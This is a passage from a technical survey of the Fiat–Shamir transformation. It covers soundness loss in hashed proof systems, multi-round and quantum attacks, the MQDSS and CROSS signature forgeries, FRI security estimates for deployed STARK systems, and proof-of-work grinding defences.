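where ε is the soundness error of the PCP and λ is the digest length in bits. The first term covers lucky challenges. The other covers collisions, and inputs that hash to a digest the prover has already used.

Chiesa and Yogev found that the squared term is too pessimistic if every hash in the tree includes its location. Suppose each leaf holds one bit. Without locations, a prover that finds a collision between a leaf for 0 and a leaf for 1 can use the pair at every position and open each to whichever bit the verifier will accept. If each leaf includes its position, a collision helps at only one position. The prover is then committed to two strings instead of one, which at most doubles its chance of a lucky challenge, and its chance of finding the collision is far below one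 half.

The prover can also work backwards. It collects many roots, derives a challenge from each, and then looks for a string that satisfies some of the challenges and whose tree happens to connect to one of those roots. It can combine this with collisions and change its plan after every hash. Chiesa and Yogev bounded all such combinations and replaced the second term, giving

Q·ε + C·Q/2^λ, with C ≤ 12·L·log2|Σ|,

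for a PCP of L symbols from an alphabet Σ, provided that λ is at least 2·log2 Q + 6. They also exhibited attacks on some PCPs that come close to this bound, so the dependence on the length L is real.

For example, take a PCP of 2^30 bits with error 2^-128, 256-bit digests and a prover that makes 2^80 queries. Grinding for lucky challenges contributes 2^-48 to the soundness error. Collisions contribute 2^-94 under the old bound and about 2^-142 under the new one. The new bound barely changes the total at this digest length, because grinding accounts for almost all of it.

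The benefit comes from shorter digests. To keep the risk at 2^-128 against 2^128 queries, the old bound requires 387-bit digests and the new one 291-bit digests. In both cases, the PCP's own error must be 2^-257 because the prover can make 2^128 attempts. If each basic check reads three bits and has error 1/2, the verifier repeats it 257 times. With further refinements, the argument in Chiesa and Yogev's example shrinks from 675 to 496 kilobytes.

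Nobody uses Micali's construction directly, because no known PCP is efficient enough. STARKs instead use a generalization with several rounds. Chiesa and Yogev did not extend their analysis to this generalization, and its lucky-challenge term can be much larger than Qε.

### Quantum provers lose less time

A quantum computer can evaluate a hash function on many inputs in superposition. Grover's search algorithm uses this to find an answerable challenge with probability about Q²ε after Q evaluations, compared with about Qε after Q classical hashes. Breaking a 40-bit challenge then takes roughly 2^20 quantum evaluations, and breaking a 128-bit challenge takes roughly 2^64. For the prover to need 2^128 evaluations, a designer must bring ε down to about 2^-256.

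Grover's algorithm gains less from extra machines than ordinary grinding, such as Bitcoin mining, where splitting the work doesn't reduce the chance of success. If M quantum computers split Q evaluations between them, each succeeds with probability about (Q/M)²ε, so their combined probability is only about Q²ε/M, compared with about Q²ε for one computer making all Q evaluations.

Don, Fehr and colleagues (2019), in *Security of the Fiat-Shamir Transformation in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model*, proved that the loss for a three-message protocol is at most order Q². Their proof turns a quantum forger into a prover for the live protocol. This prover measures one of the forger's hash queries, chosen at random, which may contain the commitment that the forger will eventually use. It sends the result to the live verifier and substitutes the verifier's challenge for the hash value. A classical proof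 loses a factor of about Q because it has to guess the right query. In the quantum case, measuring the query also disturbs the forger's state, and the bound is worse by another factor of about Q. Liu and Zhandry independently proved a loss of order Q⁹ at the same time.

In 2020, Don and colleagues tightened the factor to (2Q + 1)² and showed that a Grover search achieves a factor of at least Q² for a large class of three-message protocols, so the bound is within a factor of about four of the best possible. Their proof of the attack covers only searches that are short relative to the number of challenges, up to about 15,000 evaluations for a 128-bit challenge. For longer searches, the usual analysis of Grover's algorithm gives the same square-root saving.

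### Leaving data out of the hash

Grinding works even against a correct implementation, and a smaller ε defeats it. Leaving part of the claim or the prover's messages out of the hash is a separate flaw, which a smaller ε may not fix.

A verifier can check two equations, A = B and C = D, together by drawing a random c modulo 101 and testing whether (A − B) + c(C − D) = 0 modulo 101. If either equation is false, at most one value of c passes, so the error is 1/101. Real systems use a much larger prime and combine checks this way when each one takes a lot of computation.

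In the hashed version, c should be the hash of all four numbers. If the programmer forgets D, the prover can choose A = B + 5, hash A, B and C, and obtain, say, c = 20. It then sets D = C + 76. The test gives 5 − 20 × 76 = −1515, which is −15 × 101, so the verifier accepts. This attack takes one hash and would also work with a hundred-digit prime.

*Secrecy and Verifiability* distinguishes the standard transformation, which hashes the commitment and the statement, from a weak variant that hashes only the commitment. To avoid the weak variant, the prototype in *VRMaaS* draws each challenge only after hashing the request identifier, the commitment to the model's weights, the verifier and configuration identifiers, and every earlier prover message.

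How a program encodes messages before hashing them also matters. If it simply joins them together, "12" followed by "3" gives the same input as "1" followed by "23", so two different sets of messages share a challenge. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft specification for an internet research group, therefore sets out how to encode the prover's messages as hash input and how to decode challenges from the hash output.

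### Programs that compute their own challenge

In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published an attack that does not depend on lucky challenges or on values omitted from the hash. It works against a family of proof systems built on the GKR (Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum) protocol, which lets a prover show that a given circuit produces a given output. Some blockchain networks use such systems.

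The attack exploits a gap between the random oracle model and real hash functions. The proof of the Qε bound assumes that the claim cannot involve the oracle. But a real hash function is a short program, so a prover that chooses the circuit can include the hash function in it.

A two-output example shows how this helps. The verifier checks the claimed outputs y0 and y1 by drawing a random number ρ and combining them into y0(1 − ρ) + y1ρ. The rest of the protocol checks only this combined value. The cheating prover claims that both outputs are 0, so the combined value is 0 for every ρ. Its circuit actually outputs ρ and ρ − 1, which are never both 0 but also combine to 0, because ρ(1 − ρ) + (ρ − 1)ρ = 0. If ρ is 7, for instance, the outputs are 7 and 6, and 7 × (−6) + 6 × 7 = 0.

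In a live exchange, the circuit could not output the verifier's challenge ρ, because the prover fixes the circuit and its input before the verifier draws ρ. In the hashed version, the circuit takes the data that the prover commits to, recomputes the commitment, and hashes it to get ρ, so the prover succeeds on its first attempt. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) leaves the Fiat–Shamir step outside its computer-checked proof and cites the result that such a circuit exists for every choice of hash function.

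Cryptographers disagree about the practical danger. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the result exciting in theory but did not expect real-world attacks, because the situations it covers are still highly contrived. Arnon and Yogev find it particularly alarming because it applies to protocols in common use. The risk depends largely on who chooses the program. It is low when a verifier accepts proofs about one fixed program from a trusted author, and higher on a network where anyone can upload a program, because attackers can then choose one that makes the attack work.

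*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) made the contrived cases look less remote by extending the attack to proof systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of Spartan and Aurora. If the first challenge depends only on the program, the program can compute that challenge and generate a statement to suit it. Fenzi's remedy derives the first challenge from the generated statement instead. The program would then have to generate a statement that fits the hash of that same statement. Fenzi proved that, with this change, the system is as sound as the underlying protocol for statements that no program generates.

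### Adding a puzzle before the challenge

Arnon and Yogev propose a more general repair, called XFS, which places a proof of work between the commitment and the challenge.

1. The prover computes its commitment and hashes it with the claim to obtain a puzzle.
2. It solves the puzzle, which takes a set amount of work ℓ.
3. It hashes the claim, the commitment and the solution to obtain the challenge, and then computes its answer.

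The verifier checks the solution, which is much faster than finding it, and recomputes the challenge. An attacking circuit would also need the solution to compute the challenge. XFS sets ℓ higher than the size of the circuit, so the circuit cannot solve the puzzle itself. The prover cannot supply the solution as an input either, because the puzzle depends on the circuit and on the input the prover has already committed to.

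A slower hash function would not work as well. The verifier has to compute the hash too, so checking the circuit's result would take it more work than evaluating the circuit.

A Bitcoin-style puzzle is also too weak here. A single random guess solves it with probability 1/ℓ, so a prover could write a guess into its circuit and retry offline with new guesses until one was right, which would take about ℓ attempts. Arnon and Yogev instead have the solver build a hash tree with ℓ/2 leaves, each of which contains the puzzle and the leaf's number. A hash of the puzzle and the root then selects λ random leaves, which the solver must open. A solver that computes at most ℓ/4 hashes after seeing the puzzle can prepare at most half of the leaves, so all λ selected leaves are ready with probability at most 2^-λ. The solver can redraw the selection by changing the tree, but even with long preparation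 beforehand, its chance of success is at most (total hashes + 1)/2^λ.

This simple version makes proofs longer. With ℓ = 2^30, λ = 128 and 32-byte digests, the openings take up about 119 kilobytes. Arnon and Yogev also give an optimized version for practical use.

The known attacks break the standard transformation in a version of the random oracle model where the circuit can also query the oracle. Arnon and Yogev proved that the repaired version, XFS, remains secure in this model if the underlying protocol meets a somewhat stronger soundness condition. When that condition holds, an attack on XFS would have to use something the model leaves out, such as a structural weakness in the hash function.

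The theorem does not cover GKR, because GKR needs a short description of the circuit and a random oracle has none. Arnon and Yogev argue that XFS still blocks the 2025 attack, which relies only on the circuit's ability to compute the challenge. They also list specially designed protocols that XFS does not protect. In one, a cheating prover could use a proof about the hash function's output instead of computing the hash.

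A prover can still grind against XFS. The error bound includes the number of hash queries multiplied by the underlying protocol's error ε, so the designer must make ε small enough to account for offline attempts. The theorem applies only to three-message protocols, and Arnon and Yogev leave protocols with more rounds to future work.

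## Protocols with several rounds can lose much more

The Qε bound from the previous section covers protocols with a single challenge, but many proof systems have more. In FRI, the verifier sends a new random number before each fold, so a table of 2^30 rows involves about thirty challenges before the verifier picks its query positions. After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a prover can work on these challenges one at a time, so a forgery may take far fewer than 1/ε hashes.

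### Beating the rounds one at a time

In the square-root protocol, a prover with a false claim can answer only if it guesses the verifier's coin toss. Suppose the two parties run this protocol 128 times, one run after another, and the verifier accepts only if every run passes. In a live exchange, the prover must guess all 128 coin tosses, so the soundness error is 2^-128.

In the hashed version, each toss is one bit of a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The prover guesses the first toss, builds a commitment that fits the guess, and hashes. If the bit comes out wrong, it tries another commitment for that run. Each run takes two tries on average. Once a run succeeds, the prover keeps it and moves to the next. After a wrong guess in the hundredth run, the prover retries only that run, because the first ninety-nine runs and their hashes stay the same. The whole forgery takes 256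 hashes on average, and fewer than about 310 in 99.9% of cases. A live verifier would have rejected at the first wrong guess and made the prover start over.

If the 128 copies run in parallel, one hash supplies all 128 challenge bits, and a forgery takes about 2^128 hashes. The interactive soundness error is 2^-128 whether the copies run in parallel or in sequence, so a designer can't tell from it which version stays secure when a hash replaces the verifier's challenges.

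Starknet gives an example of a flawed verifier. The protocol has 96 rounds, and the verifier accepts any proof if the random message it sends starts with a 0 in every round. This rule adds only 2^-96 to the live error, but a prover that computes its own challenges can satisfy it with about 192 hashes.

### The general loss

A protocol with r challenges has 2r + 1 messages, since the prover sends both the first and the last. If its soundness error is ε, a prover that computes Q hashes can get a false claim accepted with probability at most about

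C(Q, r) · ε,

where C(Q, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the Q hashes. The reason is that a finished proof contains r challenges, each of which came from one of the prover's hashes. Their order is fixed, because each hash covers the challenges before it. Take any one choice of r hashes and let a live verifier supply those r values instead. The prover then faces an ordinary live exchange, in which it succeeds with probability at most ε. The union bound adds up all the choices.

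For one challenge, this gives Qε again. For r challenges, C(Q, r) grows like Q^r, and the soundness error of some protocols increases by nearly that factor. Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2023) show in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)* that a prover attacking r sequential runs can use Q/r hashes on each and succeed with probability about (Q/r)^r · ε, if each challenge has many more than Q possible values. They call this example contrived because a designer would normally repeat a three-message protocol in parallel.

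A protocol with only two rounds can lose nearly half its bits of security. If each round has an error of 2^-64, the error is 2^-128 when the protocol is run interactively, but a prover that can attack the rounds one at a time needs only about 2^65 hashes. Nethermind's researchers and their co-authors warn that a fall from 100 bits of security to 70 would be devastating in a deployed system.

A designer could make up for the loss with a smaller live error ε, but the general bound requires an impractically small one. With 2^80 hashes and thirty challenges, C(Q, r) is about 2^2292, so ε would have to be below 2^-2292 for the bound to give any guarantee. According to Attema and colleagues, designers often ignore the loss.

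Quantum provers can increase the loss further. Don and colleagues proved that the loss for r challenges is at most of order Q^(2r), and that a Grover search in each round reaches this bound up to a factor that depends only on r. In the two-round example, each round takes roughly 2^32 quantum evaluations, compared with 2^64 ordinary hashes.

### Sixteen parallel copies of a four-round protocol

Parallel repetition protects the square-root protocol because each copy has only one challenge. If each copy has several challenges, a prover can beat some copies in the first round, others in the second, and so on. Attema and colleagues found this attack and proved how well it works.

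Suppose a protocol has four challenges, and in each round a cheating prover can prepare a message for which a 2^-10 share of the possible challenges is lucky. One lucky challenge turns the false claim into a true one, so the prover can complete that copy honestly whatever the later challenges are. An example is the value of c that lets false equations pass the previous section's combined check.

A live prover has four chances in each copy, so the error of one copy is about 4 × 2^-10 = 2^-8. With sixteen copies in parallel, the prover must get a lucky challenge at some point in every copy, so the error is about 2^-128.

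In the hashed version, one 256-bit hash can supply the 160 challenge bits that the sixteen copies need in each round. The prover varies its first messages until at least four copies get lucky challenges. It then keeps those messages and, in the second round, varies the messages of the other twelve copies until four more get lucky. It can ignore the first four, which now pass with any challenge. The number of hashes for a round is 2^40 divided by the number of ways to choose four of the remaining copies, where 2^40 is the number of hashes needed to get lucky challenges in four particular copies.

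| Round | Copies left to beat | Ways to choose four | Expected hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,820 | 600 million |
| 2 | 12 | 495 | 2.2 billion |
| 3 | 8 | 70 | 16 billion |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.1 trillion |

The total is about 2^40 hashes, nearly all in the last round, and the graphics card from the previous section would finish in about two minutes. The prover needs even fewer hashes if it beats extra copies early, when it has more copies left to choose from. If it aims for five, four, four and three copies in successive rounds, the total falls to about 290 billion hashes, or 2^38.

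Suppose a protocol has r rounds and is run as t copies, with a chance p of a lucky challenge. The theorem of Attema and colleagues shows that a cheating prover who computes Q hashes can succeed with probability at least ½ · (Q/r)^r · p^t, as long as Q is not too large and t and Q are multiples of r. In the example, a prover who computes 2^38 hashes has at least a 1 in 131,000 chance of success. If the loss were only a factor of Q, the chance would be 2^-90.

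The attack contradicts a rule of thumb, described by Nethermind, that a protocol keeps its security after hashing as long as every round is strong enough alone. Each round appears to have 160 bits of security, because a prover would need 2^160 hashes to beat all sixteen copies in a single round. The prover avoids this work by spreading the copies over four rounds.

Adding copies increases security only slowly. With 52 copies, the prover has to beat an average of 13 per round. Beating 13 particular copies would take 2^130 hashes, but the prover can count whichever copies it happens to beat. By aiming for 15, 14, 12 and 11 copies in the four rounds, it needs fewer than 2^111 hashes in total.

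Larger challenges work better than more copies. Attema and colleagues also proved that a single copy with the multi-round form of special soundness loses only a factor of Q + 1, however many rounds it has. Four rounds with a cheating chance of 2^-130 each give the same live error as the sixteen copies, 2^-128, but a forger needs about 2^130 hashes.

A designer could still make this mistake when the arithmetic uses 64-bit numbers. One 64-bit challenge is too weak, so the designer might run the check twice in parallel, expecting 128 bits of security. Nethermind calculates that breaking two copies of λ bits each takes about 2^λ + 2^λ hashes, which is 2^65 here. In 2023, its researchers knew of no deployed protocol with this flaw, but they described a flawed variant of the Plonky2 proof system that they considered arguably more natural than the real design.

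### Forged signatures

Designers of digital signatures had already made this mistake. Many signature schemes are hashed identification protocols, in which the signer proves that it knows a secret key and includes the message in the hash. A forger tries to produce a valid proof without the key.

MQDSS was a candidate in NIST's competition for signatures that resist quantum computers. Its identification protocol has two challenges, a number with 31 possible values and a coin toss, and a forger that guesses either one correctly passes. The chance of passing one copy is 1/31 + 30/31 × 1/2, or about 52%, and the version aimed at 128 bits of security used 135 copies in parallel. *Forgery Attacks on MQDSSv2.0* (Kales and Zaverucha, 2019) describes a forger that attacks the two challenges separately. It changes a random value in the signature until at least 41 copies have the number it guessed, then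 varies its second messages until the coin tosses of the remaining copies, at most 94, all match its guesses. This takes about 2^95 hash calls in total.

Kales and Zaverucha tested the attack on a version of MQDSS cut to 40 copies, which should have provided about 38 bits of security. They produced ten forgeries, which took an average of 2^28 hash calls each and at most 12 minutes on a desktop computer. The designers of MQDSS confirmed the attack the next day. Their security proof was correct, but its bound allowed for a large loss, which they had attributed to the proof technique and not to the scheme itself. Kales and Zaverucha estimated that the scheme needed 184 copies instead of 135.

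The problem appeared again in CROSS, a candidate in NIST's later call for additional signatures. CROSS shortens its signatures by fixing how often one value appears in the second challenge, because that value has a short answer. Its designers had allowed for the Kales–Zaverucha attack when they chose the number of copies. Battagliola, Longo and colleagues, in *A Revision of CROSS Security*, improved the attack by guessing the common value slightly more often than it occurs. The copies that the forger beat in the first round accept either value, so wrong guesses there do no harm. One parameter set in CROSS's first-round NIST submission fell from 128 bits of security to 97.5. The "fast" sets, whose second challenge is more balanced, kept their full security.

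### Finding the weakest round

Ordinary soundness assumes the prover gets only one pass through the protocol. Two stronger definitions cover a prover that can go back and try again.

Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner introduced state-restoration soundness in 2016. In this model, the prover still interacts with a live verifier but may return it to any earlier point and ask for a new challenge from there, up to a set number of times. An offline prover does the same thing when it changes a message and hashes again, so a bound on the state-restoration error carries over to the hashed protocol. The error can be hard to calculate because the analysis must cover every order in which a prover might revisit earlier points.

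Round-by-round soundness, which Canetti and colleagues introduced in 2019, is stricter and easier to use. The analyst labels every possible partial exchange as doomed or not doomed, under three conditions:

1. If the claim is false, the exchange starts out doomed.
2. If the exchange is still doomed at the end, the verifier rejects.
3. Whatever the prover sends in round i of a doomed exchange, the next challenge rescues it with probability at most ε_i.

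Nobody has to be able to compute the labels efficiently, since they appear only in the proof.

When the prover makes a false claim, the exchange starts doomed, and the verifier accepts only if it ends not doomed. To be accepted, the prover therefore needs a hash that takes the exchange out of the doomed state, and a hash in round i does this with probability at most ε_i. If the prover computes Q_i hashes in round i, it succeeds with probability at most the sum of Q_i · ε_i over all rounds. For a total of Q hashes, this sum is largest when they all go to the round with the largest error, so the bound is Q times that error, however many rounds there are. The prover can't combine partial progress from several rounds, because the exchange stays doomed until a single hash changes that.

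In the sequential square-root protocol, the worst round has an error of 1/2 under any labelling. For the sixteen copies, one labelling marks the exchange as doomed if the prover has beaten fewer than 5, 9, 13 and 16 copies after rounds one, two, three and four. To escape in the first round, the prover must beat at least five of the sixteen copies, which has probability at most 4,368 × 2^-50, or about 2^-38. In the second and third rounds, it must again beat at least five more, but from fewer remaining copies, so the probability is lower. In the last round, it must beat at least four more, which has probability at most 2^-40. The worst round's error is therefore about 2^-38, so a prover that computes Q hashes succeeds with probability at most about Q/2^38. The best attack above matches this bound.

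Starknet considers it hard to find a protocol that is sound in the ordinary sense but not round by round, except for contrived examples. MQDSS and CROSS suggest more caution. Neither is a STARK, but both were proposed as standards, and the multi-round attack had a real effect on the security of both.

### What the proofs cover for FRI

Systems based on FRI were already protecting large sums before anyone published a formal analysis of FRI's hashed form. Two analyses appeared in 2023, and both proved that FRI is sound round by round. StarkWare, which developed ethSTARK, added one to *ethSTARK Documentation* (Ben-Sasson, 2021). Alexander Block and his co-authors, including researchers at Nethermind, published the other.

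For FRI, the worst-round error is the larger of two terms. In the form that Block and Tiwari, in *On the Concrete Security of Non-interactive FRI* (2024), used for their calculations, it is

max{ (m + ½)^7 · N² / (3 · ρ^(3/2) · |F|), (1 − δ)^ℓ }.

The first term covers the folding rounds. It bounds the chance that folding with a random number α turns bad data into something close to a low-degree polynomial. N is the length of the encoded data, ρ is the rate, and |F| is the size of the field from which the verifier draws α. The second term covers the query round, in which the prover must pass checks at ℓ random positions. The designer chooses m, which must be at least 3. A larger m allows a slightly larger distance δ but increases the folding term.

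FRI avoids the security loss of parallel copies because all its queries come from one challenge at the end, so a prover can't pass ten queries in one round and ten in the next. Each fold also uses one challenge from a large field instead of several from a small one.

The same Nethermind paper also covers complete proof systems. Designers normally analyse such a system by assuming that the prover sends true low-degree polynomials, but FRI guarantees only that the data are close to such polynomials. The paper shows that a proof of round-by-round soundness made under this assumption still holds without it, though the system's own error grows by a factor of at most 1/(2η√ρ), where η is the gap between δ and 1 − √ρ. With ρ = 1/4 and η = 0.05, this factor is 20, a loss of about four bits. The paper works out the full proof for systems like Plonky2 and outlines it for ethSTARK and RISC Zero.

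Round-by-round soundness also limits how much a quantum computer helps a cheating prover. The Nethermind paper bounds a quantum prover's success by about Q times its classical bound, so the main term is Q² times the worst-round error, and the exponent of Q does not grow with the number of folds.

### The 2024 check of deployed settings

Block and Tiwari then collected the FRI settings that eight projects were using in May 2024 and calculated their security after hashing, once with the best proven value of δ and once with a larger value that rests on a conjecture.

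For example, RISC Zero, which proves that a program ran correctly, used a rate ρ of 1/4, fifty queries and tables of 2^24 rows. With m = 3, the proven bound on a cheating prover's chance of surviving a query is 7/6 × √ρ = 7/12, so fifty queries give an error of about 2^-39. The folding term is below 2^-53, so the queries limit the security. Block and Tiwari reserve one bit for hash collisions and round down, which leaves 37 bits. Under the conjecture, the bound per query is ρ itself, so fifty queries give 2^-100, which leaves 99 bits. The table gives the results for six of the eight projects.

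| System | Use | Target bits | Proven bits | Conjectured bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plonky2 | Software library for proofs | 100 | 38 | 99 |
| SHARP | Verifier for smart contracts | 96 | 59 | 95 |
| dYdX | Cryptocurrency exchange | 80 | 52 | 79 |
| Miden VM, lower setting | Virtual machine, then in testing | 96 | 45 | 96 |
| Miden VM, higher setting | Same | 128 | 67 | 128 |
| RISC Zero | Proofs of program execution | 100 | 37 | 99 |
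| era-boojum | Planned prover for the zkSync network | 100 | 50 | 99 |

The conjectured figures are within one bit of their targets, so hashing itself weakened these systems very little. The proven figures are between 27 and 62 bits lower than the conjectured ones. A graphics card can compute 2^37 hashes in about 14 seconds, but that would not necessarily be enough to forge a RISC Zero proof, because the proven figure is only a lower bound on the work an attack needs. The best attacks known in 2024 needed as much work as the conjecture implied, and the operators were relying on nobody finding a better one.

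Another of the eight projects, the software library lambdaworks, offered settings that reached 81, 99 and 127 proven bits for targets of 80, 100 and 128. These settings produce larger proofs than those that rely on the conjecture. At the 100-bit target, the proven setting uses 104 queries and a proof of up to 5.7 megabytes, compared with 41 queries and 2.2 megabytes.

If the other systems used a field of about 2^128 elements, they could not reach 100 proven bits by adding queries alone, because the folding term is too large even for a table of 1,024 rows. They would also need a larger field. Block and Tiwari found that a 192-bit field was enough for tables of up to 2^25 rows.

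The study covers only FRI, and a complete system may be weaker. It also leaves out some common shortcuts. Most systems combine many columns of data into one before running FRI, often weighting them by powers of a single random number. Combining t columns this way multiplies the folding term by t, so 256 columns reduce that round's security by eight bits. Splitting a polynomial into four or eight parts at each fold also reduces security by a few bits.

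LambdaClass' *A sharper look at FRI* describes a 2025 paper by Ben-Sasson, Carmon, Haböck, Kopparty and Saraf that proves better bounds for standard FRI, so calculations that use it can give more proven bits than the 2024 figures. Garreta, Mohnblatt and Wagner (2025) give a much simpler security proof in *A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI*, which they hope will help others check complete proof systems by computer.

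## Proof of work as a price on each attempt

A prover attacking FRI's query round can keep hashing until the query positions derived from the hash miss its errors. More queries make each try less likely to succeed, but they make the proof longer. According to a16z crypto's *SNARK Security and Performance*, each repetition in a hash-based proof system adds only about two to four bits of security and increases the work of verification, so designers have an incentive to settle for low security. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) describes the same conflict at the Ethereum Foundation, whose proofs must be small enough to spread across the network in time.

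Designers can also make each attempt take more computation. A proof of work is a puzzle that takes many hashes to solve and one to check. Dwork and Naor introduced the idea, and *Post-Quantum Blockchain Proofs of Work* (Cojocaru, Garay and colleagues, 2020) mentions spam and denial-of-service attacks among the problems it might solve. A puzzle that takes a second hardly bothers someone sending one email, but a spammer sending a million would need more than eleven days of computing. Similarly, an honest STARK prover needs only one set of query positions, while a cheating one needs an enormous number. STARK documents often call this defence "grinding", the same word they use for the attack.

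### How the step works

Starknet's *Technical Overview* places the puzzle after all the prover's commitments and before the query positions. The prover and verifier proceed as follows.

1. The prover makes its last commitment. The hash of everything so far gives a state s.
2. The prover tries one number after another until it finds a 64-bit number n, called a nonce, for which the hash of s and n starts with g zero bits.
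3. The prover adds n to the hashed data and derives the query positions from the result.
4. It opens those positions and includes n in the proof. The verifier computes the hash of s and n, checks the zeros, and derives the same positions.

Each nonce works with probability 2^-g, so the honest prover needs about 2^g hashes on average, or 65,536 when g = 16. The nonce adds eight bytes to the proof.

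If the positions hit a cheating prover's errors, the prover can change a commitment and solve the puzzle for the new state, or keep the commitments and look for another valid nonce. Either way, it needs another 2^g hashes on average to get new positions.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. If the positions depended only on the commitments, a cheating prover could check the positions for each set of commitments, discard the sets that failed, and solve the puzzle only for the one that worked. If the queries provide 80 bits of security and the puzzle has 20, a forgery would then take about 2^80 + 2^20 hashes, hardly more than with no puzzle. When the positions depend on the nonce, it takes about 2^100. In LambdaClass' specification *STARKs protocol*, the prover adds the nonce to the transcript before it samples the first position.

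### Counting the bits

Let ε be the chance that one set of positions misses the errors. A cheating prover that computes Q hashes finds about Q/2^g valid nonces. Each one gives it a set of positions, so by the union bound its chance of success is at most about

Q · ε / 2^g.

Without the puzzle, the bound was Qε, so the puzzle adds g bits to the security of the query round. Plonky3's *Soundness and Security* gives this security as −log2(ε) plus the proof-of-work bits.

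The verifier can use those bits to drop queries. The number it can drop depends on how much each query contributes, which depends on the rate ρ and on what the designer is willing to assume. The table includes the most cautious option, unique decoding, in which the designer sets the distance δ so low that at most one low-degree polynomial can lie within it.

| Rate and assumption | Bits per query | Queries that 16 bits replace | Queries that 20 bits replace |
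|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, conjectured | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| 1/2, proven, with δ near 1 − √ρ | 0.5 | 32 | 40 |
| 1/2, proven, unique decoding | 0.415 | about 39 | about 48 |
| 1/16, conjectured | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1/16, proven, unique decoding | 0.91 | about 18 | about 22 |

The puzzle replaces more queries when each query adds fewer bits of security, so it helps designers who want proven security more than those who accept the conjecture. According to comments in Winterfell, Facebook's open-source library for building STARKs, proven security usually takes two to three times as many queries as conjectured security at the same level.

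Two existing systems show the difference. The virtual machine Miden has a 128-bit setting, published on the documentation site docs.rs, with 27 queries at blowup 16 and a 21-bit puzzle. Under the conjecture, the queries provide 27 × 4 = 108 bits and the puzzle brings the total to 129, of which the designers set aside one bit for other errors. Without the puzzle, Miden would need 33 queries. OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, aims for 100 proven bits. At blowup 2 it uses 193 queries and a 20-bit puzzle, according to *OpenVM v1.5.0*, an audit by the security firm Cantina. Without the puzzle, it would need 241 queries.

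If researchers disprove a conjecture about codes, each query may provide fewer bits of security than assumed, but the proof-of-work puzzle still takes 2^g hashes. Succinct's *Security Model* describes a version of SP1 that keeps enough queries for 100 conjectured bits and adds a 16-bit puzzle. Succinct would previously have counted this as 116 bits, but after recent attacks on the conjectures it claims 100, so the puzzle in effect provides a margin.

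### Proof size against prover time

*WHIR* (Arnon, Chiesa and colleagues, 2024) compares several tests for low-degree polynomials, including FRI, and its figures allow a rough estimate of how much proof of work shortens a proof. For a polynomial with 2^24 coefficients, a rate of 1/2 and a target of 128 conjectured bits, the FRI proof took up 306 KiB. The FRI tests used a 22-bit puzzle, which left 106 bits for the queries. At one bit per query, that makes 106 queries of at most 2.9 KiB each. Without the puzzle the verifier would need 22 more queries, so the proof could grow by up to about 64 KiB, or a fifth. The true increase would be somewhat smaller, because queries share some of the digests near the root of each hash tree.

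The puzzle takes about 4.2 million hashes, or about four seconds on a machine that computes a million hashes a second. The whole FRI prover took 28 seconds on one processor thread. Lowering the rate from 1/2 to 1/4 would shorten the proof more, to 177 KiB, but the prover would take 47 seconds.

Each bit added to g replaces the same number of queries as the one before but doubles the honest prover's work.

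| Proof-of-work bits g | Average number of hashes | Time at a million hashes a second | Time at 10 billion hashes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 4 milliseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds | 7 microseconds |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 second | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 2 minutes |

Raising the proof of work from 20 bits to 32 multiplies the work by 4,096 but replaces only twelve more queries at one bit each. According to docs.rs' *Struct ProofOptions*, the reference page for the Winterfell library's settings, values above about 20 will slow the prover noticeably. The library stops with an error if a user asks for more than 32.

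Arnon and colleagues instead increase the puzzle's difficulty with the size of the computation. For a polynomial with 2^m coefficients, WHIR's query rounds use m + log2(1/ρ) − 3 bits of proof of work, so the average number of hashes is one eighth of the length of the encoded data. The prover has to encode and hash all that data anyway, so the puzzle stays a modest part of its work at any size. At a rate of 1/2, this rule gives 16 bits for 2^18 coefficients, 22 for 2^24 and 28 for 2^30.

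These choices affect how to read the comparison with STIR, which used a 22-bit puzzle throughout. At 2^24 coefficients, WHIR also used 22 bits, and the proofs were almost the same size, 157 KiB for WHIR and 160 KiB for STIR. At 2^18, WHIR used 16 bits and its proofs were larger, at 119 KiB against 114 KiB. At 2^30, it used 28 bits and its proofs were smaller, at 187 KiB against 200 KiB. Some of WHIR's size advantage on large polynomials may therefore come from its harder puzzle. The puzzle does not explain its faster verification, since WHIR's verifier took about a quarter of STIR's time even at 2^24, where both used 22 bits.

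### Every weak round needs its own puzzle

A puzzle before the query positions doesn't protect earlier challenges. A cheating prover can vary its commitment and hash, without solving a puzzle, until it gets a lucky folding challenge α. It can then complete the proof honestly and solve the final puzzle once. If the folding round has 84 bits of security and the puzzle takes about 2^20 hashes, a forgery takes about 2^84 + 2^20 hashes, however many queries follow.

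In a protocol with round-by-round soundness, if each round i has error ε_i and a puzzle of g_i bits, a prover that computes Q_i hashes in round i succeeds with probability at most the sum of Q_i · ε_i / 2^(g_i) over all rounds. The system's security is therefore that of its weakest round, measured as log2(1/ε_i) + g_i. Puzzle bits from different rounds do not add up, because an attacker needs to beat only one round. The honest prover has to solve every puzzle, but its work is only the sum of the work for each one. Twenty-five puzzles of 16 bits take about 1.6 million hashes, fewer than one puzzle of 21 bits.

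OpenVM has separate puzzles for the folding and query phases. Its challenges come from a field with about 2^123.5 elements. In the worst case that Cantina considered, the prover combines 30,000 columns of 2^25 rows, which leaves the folding phase with 83.6 bits. A 16-bit puzzle raises this to 99.6. The queries provide 80.1 bits, and a 20-bit puzzle raises this to 100.1. Cantina reported the folding phase's 0.4-bit shortfall as a low-severity problem, because the settings were supposed to provide 100 bits.

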